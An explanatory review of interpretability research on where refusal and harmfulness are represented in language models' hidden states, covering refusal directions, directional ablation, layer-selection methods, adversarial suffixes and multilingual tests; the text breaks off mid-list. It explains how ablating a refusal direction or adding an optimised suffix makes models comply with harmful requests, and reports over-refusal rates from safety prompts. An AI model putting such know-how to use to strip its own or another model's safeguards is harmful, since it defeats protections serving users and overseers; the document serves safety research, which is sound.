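# Locating Safety Features and Safety-Critical Layers in Language Models from Their Hidden States

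## What does it mean to locate safety inside a language model?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train AI assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or a plan to defraud someone. Anyone can see the refusal, but the steps inside the network that produce it are much harder to see. Researchers have tried to find out where in the network those steps happen.

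Researchers have tried to locate safety in two main ways. Some record the vectors that pass from one layer to the next and look for a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Others measure how much safe behaviour depends on different weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Both kinds of study lead to conclusions like "safety sits in the middle layers", but the meaning of such a conclusion depends heavily on the test behind it.

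### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. Gemma 2B has 18 layers and Llama-3 70B has 80. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a token position is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea.

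In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, layer $l$ updates the stream at position $i$ in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention block comes first and takes in the hidden states at positions 1 to $i$, so it can carry information from earlier tokens to position $i$. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on position $i$ alone. Both blocks add to the stream without overwriting it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

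Each layer computes its update with six matrices, four in the attention block and two in the MLP. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, the query and key matrices determine how strongly position $i$ draws on each earlier position, the value matrix determines what content it draws, and the output matrix turns that content into a vector that the head adds to the stream. The MLP has an in matrix (also "up-projection") and an out matrix ("down-projection"). Each row of the in matrix belongs to one neuron and determines how strongly that neuron fires on the current hidden state. The matching column of the out matrix is the vector that the neuron adds. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses this structure to write a layer's whole update as a sum of one vector per head and one per neuron. The paper also accounts for the model's rescaling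 of the hidden state before each block, which the equation above omits.

### Why researchers read the last tokens of the prompt

Software wraps every request to a chat model in a template. A marker before the request opens the user's turn, and a few fixed tokens after it close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call the tokens after the request *post-instruction tokens*, and most hidden-state studies take their readings there, usually at the last one.

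*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao et al., 2024) gives the reason for reading the vector at the last token. That token, and therefore its embedding, is the same whatever the user asked, but its vector at the final layer produces "Sure" for one request and "I cannot" for another. The layers must have introduced the whole difference, and since an MLP works on only one position, attention must first have carried information there from the request. A difference at one of the request's own tokens would prove much less, because the vectors for "bomb" and "cake" already differ before the first layer.

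By this argument, a difference at the last token must come from the layers, but it may not be about harm. If the harmful prompts in an experiment are also longer or blunter, those differences will show up at the last token too.

### Directions and projections

A hidden state has thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the average hidden state at some layer is (5, 6) over a set of harmful prompts and (2, 2) over a set of harmless ones. The *difference in means* is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which is a *direction*.

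Suppose a new prompt has hidden state (4, 3). Its *projection* on the direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The harmful average projects to 7.8 and the harmless average to 2.8, so the new prompt falls between them, slightly closer to the harmless average. The projection measures how strongly the feature is present. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, and the most basic probe compares the projection with a threshold.

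Researchers also use this direction to change the hidden state. *Activation addition* adds the difference vector, so (4, 3) becomes (7, 7), which projects to 9.8. *Directional ablation* subtracts the component of (4, 3) along the direction, leaving (1.12, −0.84), which projects to zero. Researchers then let the remaining layers run and check whether the output has changed. When removing a direction reduces refusals and adding it causes them, researchers call it a refusal direction.

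### The models and the yardstick

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. The same model after instruction and safety training is an *aligned model*. Researchers often compare the two to check that a pattern comes from safety training and not from language in general. Models also differ in how many of their weights they apply to each token. A *dense* model applies all of them. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model has many alternative MLPs in each layer, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights and applies about 3 billion to each token.

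The usual measure of safety is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. For Llama 3 8B, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 41.2% for the base model and 15.3% for the aligned one on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, a harder collection, the aligned model's rate is 30.5%. Li and colleagues, using 520 requests from another source and their own criterion for compliance, report 5.77% for the aligned model. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, although changes in ASR within one paper are comparable.

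### Three senses of "located at layer k"

The weakest claim is that a probe on the hidden states at layer $k$ can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A stronger claim is that changing the hidden state at layer $k$ changes what the model does, for instance that it refuses less when researchers ablate a direction there. The third claim is that scaling, perturbing or retraining the weights of layer $k$ makes the model safer or less safe. Li and colleagues identify "safety layers", a contiguous block in the middle of the network, by both comparing hidden states and scaling weights, while Qi and colleagues' Expected Safety Impact scores every weight separately.

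People want to locate safety for practical reasons, and different uses need different senses of location. One use of location in the weights is to protect an aligned model's refusals during fine-tuning, which tends to erode them even when the new data are harmless. In Li and colleagues' experiments on four models, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share of harmful questions answered by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Freezing the weights of the safety layers reduced that rise to 3.5 points. Another use is targeted repair. Chu and colleagues strengthened the heads and neurons they had tied to refusal, which raised the share of safe responses under an automated jailbreak attack from 43.2% to 69.7% on average over six models, with a 1.7% loss in accuracy on ordinary tasks. A monitor that raises an alarm based on hidden states needs only the weakest sense of location, which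 is that harm can be detected from the hidden states at the layer being monitored.

If the same layers passed all three tests, none of this would need spelling out. They don't.

### How a layer can pass one test and fail another

The clearest safety example comes from models that take speech as input. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) turned 588 harmful prompts into speech and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. At each of several layers, they computed the difference in means and measured how well projecting onto that direction separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They also measured how much the model's tendency to refuse falls when they remove the direction at that layer alone. They defined this tendency as the margin, at the first output token, between words that open a refusal and words that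 open an answer.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, the projection separated the prompts almost perfectly at every layer chosen for intervention. Removing the direction lowered the margin by only 0.10 at layer 8, but by 7.10 at layer 16, from an average of 6.85 to just below zero. Random directions had almost no effect at any of these layers. Layer 8 therefore nearly fails the intervention test despite its near-perfect result on the reading test.

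Part of that 7.10 is due to the wording of the prompts, because only the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally phrased harmless prompts, the effect shrank to 1.79 at layer 16 and 0.03 at layer 8, so it was still much larger at layer 16.

Removing information from a layer may make so little difference because nothing downstream uses it in that form. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes decodability as a property of the reader, since a probe can succeed on a signal that the network does not use. The network may also hold the information in more than one place. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes such a case in a model that uses selective scans in place of a transformer's attention. Harm was perfectly readable from the scan's step size. Replacing the step size with a constant left harm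 just as readable further on, and the refusal rate hardly moved (91.7% before, 95.8% after, on only 24 generations).

A third possibility is *self-repair*, in which later layers rebuild what the experimenter removed. Foo and Lee tested for it by removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, and the margin fell by 6.01. This drop suggests self-repair but doesn't establish it, because the group includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself. They reasonably conclude that removing a direction at one layer shows where the margin depends on that direction, but not where the model computes refusal.

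Intervening at late layers can also fail because the choice of words is nearly fixed by then. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion instead of safety, again in Qwen2.5-Omni. Their probe did best at the last layer, layer 27. Adding a "joy" direction there changed the emotional tone of the output no more than a random vector did (0.02 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1). Adding it at four layers between 10 and 22 shifted the tone by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, which overstates the advantage of earlier layers because it compares four layers with one. Adding the direction at layer 18 alone shifted the tone by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. In one of their three models, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for probing, so intervening earlier than the best probing layer is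 not a general rule.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the same mismatch for refusal in Gemma and Llama models. The layers that most cleanly separated harmful from harmless prompts were not the ones where altering the hidden states had the most effect, though the test used only 32 harmful prompts.

Earlier work on factual recall also found a gap between hidden states and weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-J, a base model from 2021, recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They garbled the subject of each sentence, restored the original hidden states around one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Then they edited MLP weights at various layers to make the model give a different answer. Over 652 facts, the choice of layer explained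 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the results of the restoration test as a predictor raised that to 94.8%. A plausible explanation is that each layer adds its output to a shared stream, so an edit at one layer can write a vector strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions, wherever the fact is stored.

The GPT-J evidence comes from an old model and concerns facts rather than refusals, but later work hasn't supported the assumption either. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that success in making a model unlearn something doesn't depend on targeting the weights that localization methods pick out. It also points out that nobody knows in advance which weights hold a given piece of knowledge, so comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree, and both could be wrong. This problem applies equally to safety.

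### Counting layers

Papers number layers differently, so a disagreement of one or two layers between them may come only from the numbering. For example, suppose a vector leaves the thirteenth layer of a model and enters the fourteenth. Arditi and colleagues index the state at the start of each layer. They count from 1 in their equations, which makes this vector layer 14, but from 0 in their table of selected directions, which makes it layer 13. Li and colleagues record the output of each layer and count from 0, so for them it is layer 12.

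Comparing layers across models of different sizes also requires *relative depth*, which is a layer's number divided by the number of layers. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and from layer 25 of 80 in Llama-3 70B. The relative depths are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model's direction comes from proportionally slightly nearer the input, although its layer number is about twice as high. Across their 13 models, relative depth ranges from 0.26 (Llama-2 70B) to 0.78 (Qwen 72B). The top of that range partly reflects their method, because the search excluded layers at 0.8 and above. Conventions for relative depth also differ slightly. Wang and colleagues place layer 27, the last of 28 counted from 0, at 1.00, whereas dividing by the number of layers would give 0.96.

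## How did researchers find directions for harmfulness and refusal?

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 set the pattern for later work. Each ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests, recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, and looked for directions that separate the two sets or predict refusal. They used different prompts, computed the direction differently, and read different layers. The choice of layers matters most for locating safety features, because a study that reads only one fixed layer can't show at what depth they appear.

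### Reading vectors from pairs of prompts

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a general method for finding directions that stand for concepts such as truth, risk or harmfulness. They record the hidden state at the last token of prompts that differ in the concept, pair the prompts, and subtract one hidden state from the other within each pair. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the axis along which these differences vary most. They call this axis the *reading vector* and project new hidden states onto it. Between 5 and 128 prompts are usually enough.

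For harmfulness, the researchers used Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023. They randomly drew 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The resulting vector correctly classified over 90% of held-out instructions.

Those two sets differed in style as well as harmfulness. AdvBench requests are terse commands, while people write to chatbots in many different ways, so some of the 90% may come from style. PCA does not prevent this, because it returns the largest source of variation, whatever that is. In their question-answering experiments, Zou and colleagues saw occasional runs do much worse than average, which they attribute to samples of prompts that happened to share some superficial feature.

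They also note that a successful reading shows only a correlation, so they tested whether the vector affects behaviour. When they added it to Vicuna's hidden states to push them towards "harmful", the model refused more harmless instructions, following 86% of them instead of 94%. It refused 99% of harmful instructions with or without the vector.

The method can be applied at any layer, and Zou and colleagues scanned the network layer by layer for dishonesty. For the harmfulness experiment, however, they report a single accuracy figure and do not name a layer. The result is evidence that Vicuna's hidden states carry the distinction, but it does not show where in the network the distinction arises.

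### What a safety prompt changes

Developers often put a short text called a *safety prompt* before the user's request. It tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked whether this works by helping the model better tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or whether the model can already tell them apart and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse.

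Their prompts were much better matched than Zou and colleagues'. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb. For example, one question asks how to construct a false narrative, and its partner asks how to construct a sturdy bridge. After discarding pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused and balancing the lengths, they had 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. They ran these through eight chat models with about 7 billion weights each, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and sampled 20 responses each time.

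Zheng and colleagues recorded one hidden state per prompt, at the last input token and the top layer. They reduced it to its first $m = 4$ principal components and fitted a logistic regression to the measured refusal rates:

$$g(x) = V^\top (x - a), \qquad f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $a$ centres it, and the columns of $V$ are the four components. The function $f_r$ gives the log-odds that the model refuses, and the refusal direction is the vector $w_r$, along which refusal becomes more likely. A second regression on the same components, with the harmful and harmless labels as its target, gave a harmfulness direction $w_h$.

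The harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't make them noticeably more separable. But all three safety prompts moved the hidden states of both kinds of question in similar ways, usually partly along the refusal direction. The models' behaviour fits these shifts. Llama-2's standard safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 complied with at least once in 20 attempts from 65% to 20%. The same prompt raised the share of harmless questions that Llama-2-chat refused at least once from 4% to 21%.

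A training experiment gives firmer evidence that recognising harm and refusing differ. Zheng and colleagues turned the safety prompt into trainable vectors and trained them to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones against it. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with 100 AdvBench requests fell from 10.3% with the original prompt to 1.4%, and refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. When they removed the refusal objective and trained the vectors only to make harmful and harmless questions easier to tell apart, compliance was 10.0%, almost the same as with the original prompt.

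These results don't show which layer the distinction comes from. Every reading is from the top layer, after all the other layers have contributed, so the distinction could have arisen at any of them. The top layer is also an awkward place to look for a concept. Its hidden state goes straight into the linear map that produces the next token, so a direction that predicts refusal there may be little more than a direction for words like "I" and "Sorry".

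### Differences in means at every layer

For some other concepts, such as truthfulness and risk, Zou and colleagues had used a small validation set to choose the best layer. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors for refusal at every layer and chose among them by their effect on what the model does. They took 128 harmful training prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A further 32 prompts of each kind served for validation. For each layer $l$ and each post-instruction token position $i$, they averaged the hidden states over each training set and subtracted:

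$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

For example, three harmful prompts might have hidden states (6, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 5) at some layer and position, and three harmless ones might have (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 5). The harmful mean is (5, 3) and the harmless mean is (2, 3), so the difference in means is (3, 0) and the direction, scaled to unit length, is (1, 0). The second entry varies a lot from prompt to prompt, but it cancels because its mean is the same in both sets.

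PCA on the same data gives a slightly different direction. Pairing the prompts in order gives the differences (5, −2), (1, 2) and (3, 0). If each difference is included with both signs, so that the set averages to zero, the main axis is about (0.96, −0.26). The longest difference influences this axis most, and the axis includes some of the irrelevant variation in the second entry. The two methods usually give similar directions (15 degrees apart here), but the difference in means is less sensitive to a few unusual pairs.

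The models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal vary together. Averaging cannot separate them, and $r_i^{(l)}$ could represent either. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does and that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Zheng and colleagues could fit the two separately because their models sometimes complied with harmful questions and sometimes refused harmless ones.

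### How the search picks one vector

The formula gives one candidate per layer and position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so there are 160 candidates. To choose among them quickly, Arditi and colleagues measured refusal without having the model write out an answer. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal in that model family (often just "I") and took the log-odds of the total. A score of 0 means a refusal and anything else are equally likely, and a positive score means a refusal is more likely.

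They then tested every candidate in three ways on the validation prompts:

- They ablated it while the model read harmful prompts, and recorded the average refusal score.
- They added it while the model read harmless prompts, and recorded the average refusal score.
- They ablated it while the model read harmless prompts, and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted, using KL divergence.

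Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate with the lowest refusal score in the first test, among those that scored above 0 in the second, had a divergence below 0.1 in the third, and came from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition excludes layers near the output, where one could suppress refusals just by blocking the word "I", because they wanted a more abstract feature than that.

They ran the search on 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights:

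| Model | Chosen layer (from 0) | Layers in model | Relative depth | Token position, counted from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 0.63 | 1st |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 0.53 | 1st |
| Qwen 14B | 23 | 40 | 0.58 | 1st |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 0.78 | 1st |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 0.63 | 5th |
| Yi 34B | 37 | 60 | 0.62 | 1st |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 0.56 | 2nd |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 0.50 | 1st |
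| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 0.44 | 1st |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 | 40 | 0.65 | 1st |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 0.26 | 1st |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 0.38 | 5th |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 80 | 0.31 | 5th |

The median relative depth is 0.56, around the middle of the network, but depth varies too much between models for the median to predict it well for any one of them. Model size doesn't explain the variation. In the Llama-2 family, the depth rises from 0.44 to 0.65 and then falls to 0.26 as the models get larger. The token position also varies. In Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models, the best vector comes from the marker that closes the user's turn, several tokens before the answer begins.

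These choices depend on the threshold in the second test as well as the cut-off at 80% of the layers. The Llama-3 70B vector scored only 0.126 in that test, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%. If the threshold had been 1 instead of 0, the search would have rejected this vector and kept the other twelve.

### Choosing a direction without looking at the output

A search that depends on a list of refusal words will misclassify refusals phrased differently. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a search would count an answer beginning "I can do that!" as a refusal, but not one beginning "Here's why I cannot help". Its method instead compares hidden states with other hidden states, without using the model's output.

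They compute the differences in means as Arditi and colleagues did, from 180 training prompts of each kind, at the last five token positions of every layer. They then judge these candidates on the 10% of layers where the cosine similarity between hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts is lowest, about three layers in a 32-layer model. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.

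For each candidate, Siu and colleagues then run four cases on 100 validation prompts of each kind. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average hidden state on harmless prompts at the judging layers, and $\bar{a}_+$ the same average after they add the candidate. Let $\bar{b}$ be the average on harmful prompts, and $\bar{b}_-$ the same after they ablate the candidate. The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

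$$\cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}_-)$$

The first term is high when adding the vector makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones inside the model, and the second is high when ablating the vector makes harmful prompts look like harmless ones. Siu and colleagues also exclude candidates from late layers and those that disturb the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

COSMIC therefore takes each candidate vector from one layer and scores it at a small set of layers. Siu and colleagues describe both interventions as taking place at the candidate's own layer. An intervention can't change hidden states at earlier layers, so a candidate from a layer after all the scoring layers leaves all four averages unchanged, and its score doesn't improve. The rule thus favours vectors from layers at or before the point where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. Arditi and colleagues'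 rule doesn't favour these layers, so the two rules could easily select different layers in the same model.

Siu and colleagues compared the rules on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights, and report that COSMIC steers refusal at least as well as the earlier rule in standard settings. It also works on weakly aligned models and on models induced to refuse everything, where a score based on refusal words doesn't help. Equal steering is not evidence that the two rules choose the same layer, because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, and vectors from neighbouring layers may well be similar enough to steer equally well. If so, the "best" layer is only slightly better than others nearby.

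### What addition and ablation each test

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen vector on new prompts. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, such as listing the health benefits of yoga. Ablating it made them answer many of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, nearly all of which they otherwise refuse. Ablation had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 2.0 percentage points in any of the 13 models. But scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in all 13, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

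Arditi and colleagues added the vector only at the layer it came from, but at every token position. They ablated it at every layer and every token position, both before and after each attention block, so that the model could never represent the direction.

Ablating the direction at every layer shows that refusal in Llama-3 8B depends on it at one or more layers, but not which ones. The direction comes from layer 12 because the search found the most useful estimate of it there. Refusals would have fallen just as much if the model used the direction only at layer 9 or only at layer 20.

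Adding the vector gives slightly more information about depth. If adding it at layer 12 causes refusals, the layers from 12 onwards can turn it into a refusal. This doesn't show that layer 12 is special, because a vector added earlier would reach the same later layers. To find out which layer matters, researchers have to ablate the vector at one layer at a time, as Foo and Lee did in their audio models.

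Arditi and colleagues' own results include an exception to the claim that models need the direction to refuse. They ran an equivalent form of the ablation on 159 requests from HarmBench. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, where a safety prompt usually goes), Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules, it complied with only 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%, so with the safety rules the larger model still refused almost everything after the ablation. Qwen 7B, however, complied with 75.5% even under Llama-2's system prompt. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 models may respond more strongly to such instructions. Llama-2 seems to have some way of refusing that this one direction doesn't capture, and later studies have looked for further directions.

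Adding a direction raises a similar difficulty, because the direction can change refusal even if it represents something else. Zou and colleagues found a direction for happiness in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and added it while the model read 500 harmful instructions. Compliance rose from 0% to 100%, but this does not show that the direction represents compliance.

Siu and colleagues also point out that ablation sets the projection to zero, which isn't the normal value for a harmless prompt. In the three-prompt example above, the harmless mean projects to 2, so ablation moves a harmful prompt past the harmless average to a value that may rarely occur in the model. Siu and colleagues credit a 2024 method by Marshall and colleagues with correcting this by restoring the harmless average after the removal. Arditi and colleagues' limit on KL divergence also gives some protection, since it rejects vectors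 whose removal changes the model's outputs on harmless prompts too much.

### The disagreement over adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a seemingly nonsensical string, found by automated search, that causes a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of the prompt. The early studies seem to disagree about whether the suffix stops the model from detecting the harm or the model still detects it and answers anyway.

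Zou and colleagues added such a suffix to the instructions they gave Vicuna-13B. The model's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% to 16%, but the reading vector still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. They concluded that Vicuna still represents the requests as harmful and must comply for some other reason.

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refuses and ran each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last token and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and those with random suffixes, but dropped to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. In those runs, the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted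 their attention from the request to the suffix.

Both vectors come from the same kind of contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, so their names alone don't show that one study measured harmfulness and the other refusal, or that suffixes affect only refusal. Zheng and colleagues' results do make that interpretation plausible. Arditi and colleagues' vector differs in that they selected it for its effect on refusal.

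The two studies also used different measures. One used accuracy, which depends on whether the harmful and harmless prompts stay apart, and the other used cosine similarity, which depends on one group's position. Suppose harmful prompts have an average projection of 8 onto a direction and harmless ones 3, and a suffix lowers these averages to 4 and −1. A classifier with a suitable threshold would separate the groups as well as before, but the harmful prompts would now be close to where the harmless ones were. Both findings could then hold for a single direction.

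Another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that this doesn't fully explain Vicuna's behavior. They used an intervention that pushes a hidden state further towards "harmful" if its projection is positive and further towards "harmless" if it is negative. With the adversarial suffix in place, this raised the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 16% to 83%, while the model still followed 92% of the harmless ones. If the suffix had moved most harmful prompts to the harmless side, the intervention would have pushed them further towards "harmless". So in Vicuna, most harmful prompts seem to stay on the harmful side in absolute terms, not only relative to harmless prompts.

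Zheng and colleagues also tested adversarial suffixes, and average compliance under attack fell from 54.1% with no safety prompt to 3.1% with their trained one. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because they optimised the suffixes on Llama-2-chat and reused them on all eight models. Average compliance was already 49.4% without any suffix, so the attack added only 4.7 percentage points.

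These are all small models from 2023 and early 2024, and Arditi and colleagues stress that their analysis covers one model and one suffix. Later work supports their narrower finding that a suffix changes the hidden state before the model starts to answer. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared representations at the last template token with and without optimised suffixes, and found that safety-related features shifted towards their opposites. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher, so the model may be treating the nonsensical suffix as a kind of code. According to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues also found that successful attacks move hidden states away from the region associated with refusal.

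This evidence suggests that suffixes probably suppress refusal-related features in other models besides Qwen 1.8B. It doesn't overturn Zou and colleagues' finding that Vicuna kept its signal for harm. To settle the question, researchers would need to find separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the same model, then measure how the same suffixes affect both.

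## Is there one safety direction or several?

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal is strongest as a claim about what controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, but a model with such a direction could still have several safety-related features. It could detect requests for malware and requests for slander in different ways, as long as both feed into the same direction before it answers. On this reading, every refusal depends on that direction, and the claim is wrong only if some refusals bypass it.

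### One direction across fourteen languages

The best support for a bottleneck comes from tests in languages other than English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families on 572 harmful prompts per language. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts alone substantially raised compliance in every language and every model. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. In the three models used for this second test, ablating any one of these directions brought compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had refused reliably. Directions from different languages are also roughly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, their similarity peaks around layer 12,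 the layer that Arditi and colleagues' search picked in Llama-3 8B.

Refusal was weak in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B complied with 56.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.4% in English. Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. The direction therefore affects refusal in Yoruba too, but harmful prompts often don't activate it strongly enough.

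Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their separation scores only partly support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score is 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, yet the model complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

These experiments change the language of the requests but keep their content and the reason for refusing them the same. They are good evidence that a model refuses a translated request through the same mechanism as the original. They can't show whether the model also uses that mechanism when it refuses for other reasons, or whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

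### Recognising harm without refusing

To separate harm from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies harmful requests that models mistakenly answer and harmless requests that they mistakenly refuse. It examines hidden states in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template that follows it.

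At each layer and position they computed two averages, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ over refused harmful requests and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ over answered harmless ones. They then scored each mistake's hidden state $h$ by which average it resembles more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

A hidden state with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.2, which places it with the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse mostly scored below zero, so the hidden states there group by whether the request is harmful. At the last template token the pattern reversed, so they group by whether the model refuses. The reversal appears in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

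The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B.

The last token of the request varies from prompt to prompt, so some of the grouping there may come from the token itself. An intervention gives firmer evidence. The researchers took a difference in means at each position to get a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell them apart, they followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers "No", and it still did with the refusal direction added. With the harmfulness direction added, it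 tended to answer "Certainly", which a general push towards refusing can't easily explain.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain the dispute over adversarial suffixes. Zhao and colleagues tested optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording and ready-made jailbreak templates, and found that certain methods weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. This could be why Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna kept its harmfulness signal, while Arditi and colleagues found that Qwen lost its refusal signal.

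A result from Gemma 2 9B fits less well with Zhao and colleagues' finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions computed from hidden states at a template token just before the answer. One runs from harmless prompts that the model answers to harmless prompts that it wrongly refuses. The other runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. If hidden states at that token grouped by refusal alone, the two directions would nearly coincide, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.10. The two findings may not conflict, because the direction for wrongly refused prompts was less stable from sample to sample (0.77, against 0.92 for the other) and Zhao and colleagues did not test this model. Still, Gemma's hidden state just before the answer seems to depend on more than whether the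 model is about to refuse.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks:

- Six sets concern safety or content policy, including general harm, hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.
- Two concern requests that the model can't fulfil, either because they need an unsupported medium such as audio or because they treat the model as a person.
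- Two concern requests that are too incomplete or indeterminate to answer.
- One comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. According to the appendix, its direction contrasts that benchmark's unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, so it isn't a direction for wrongly refusing.

For each set they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 ordinary ones. The cosine similarities for five of the directions, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, show the spread:

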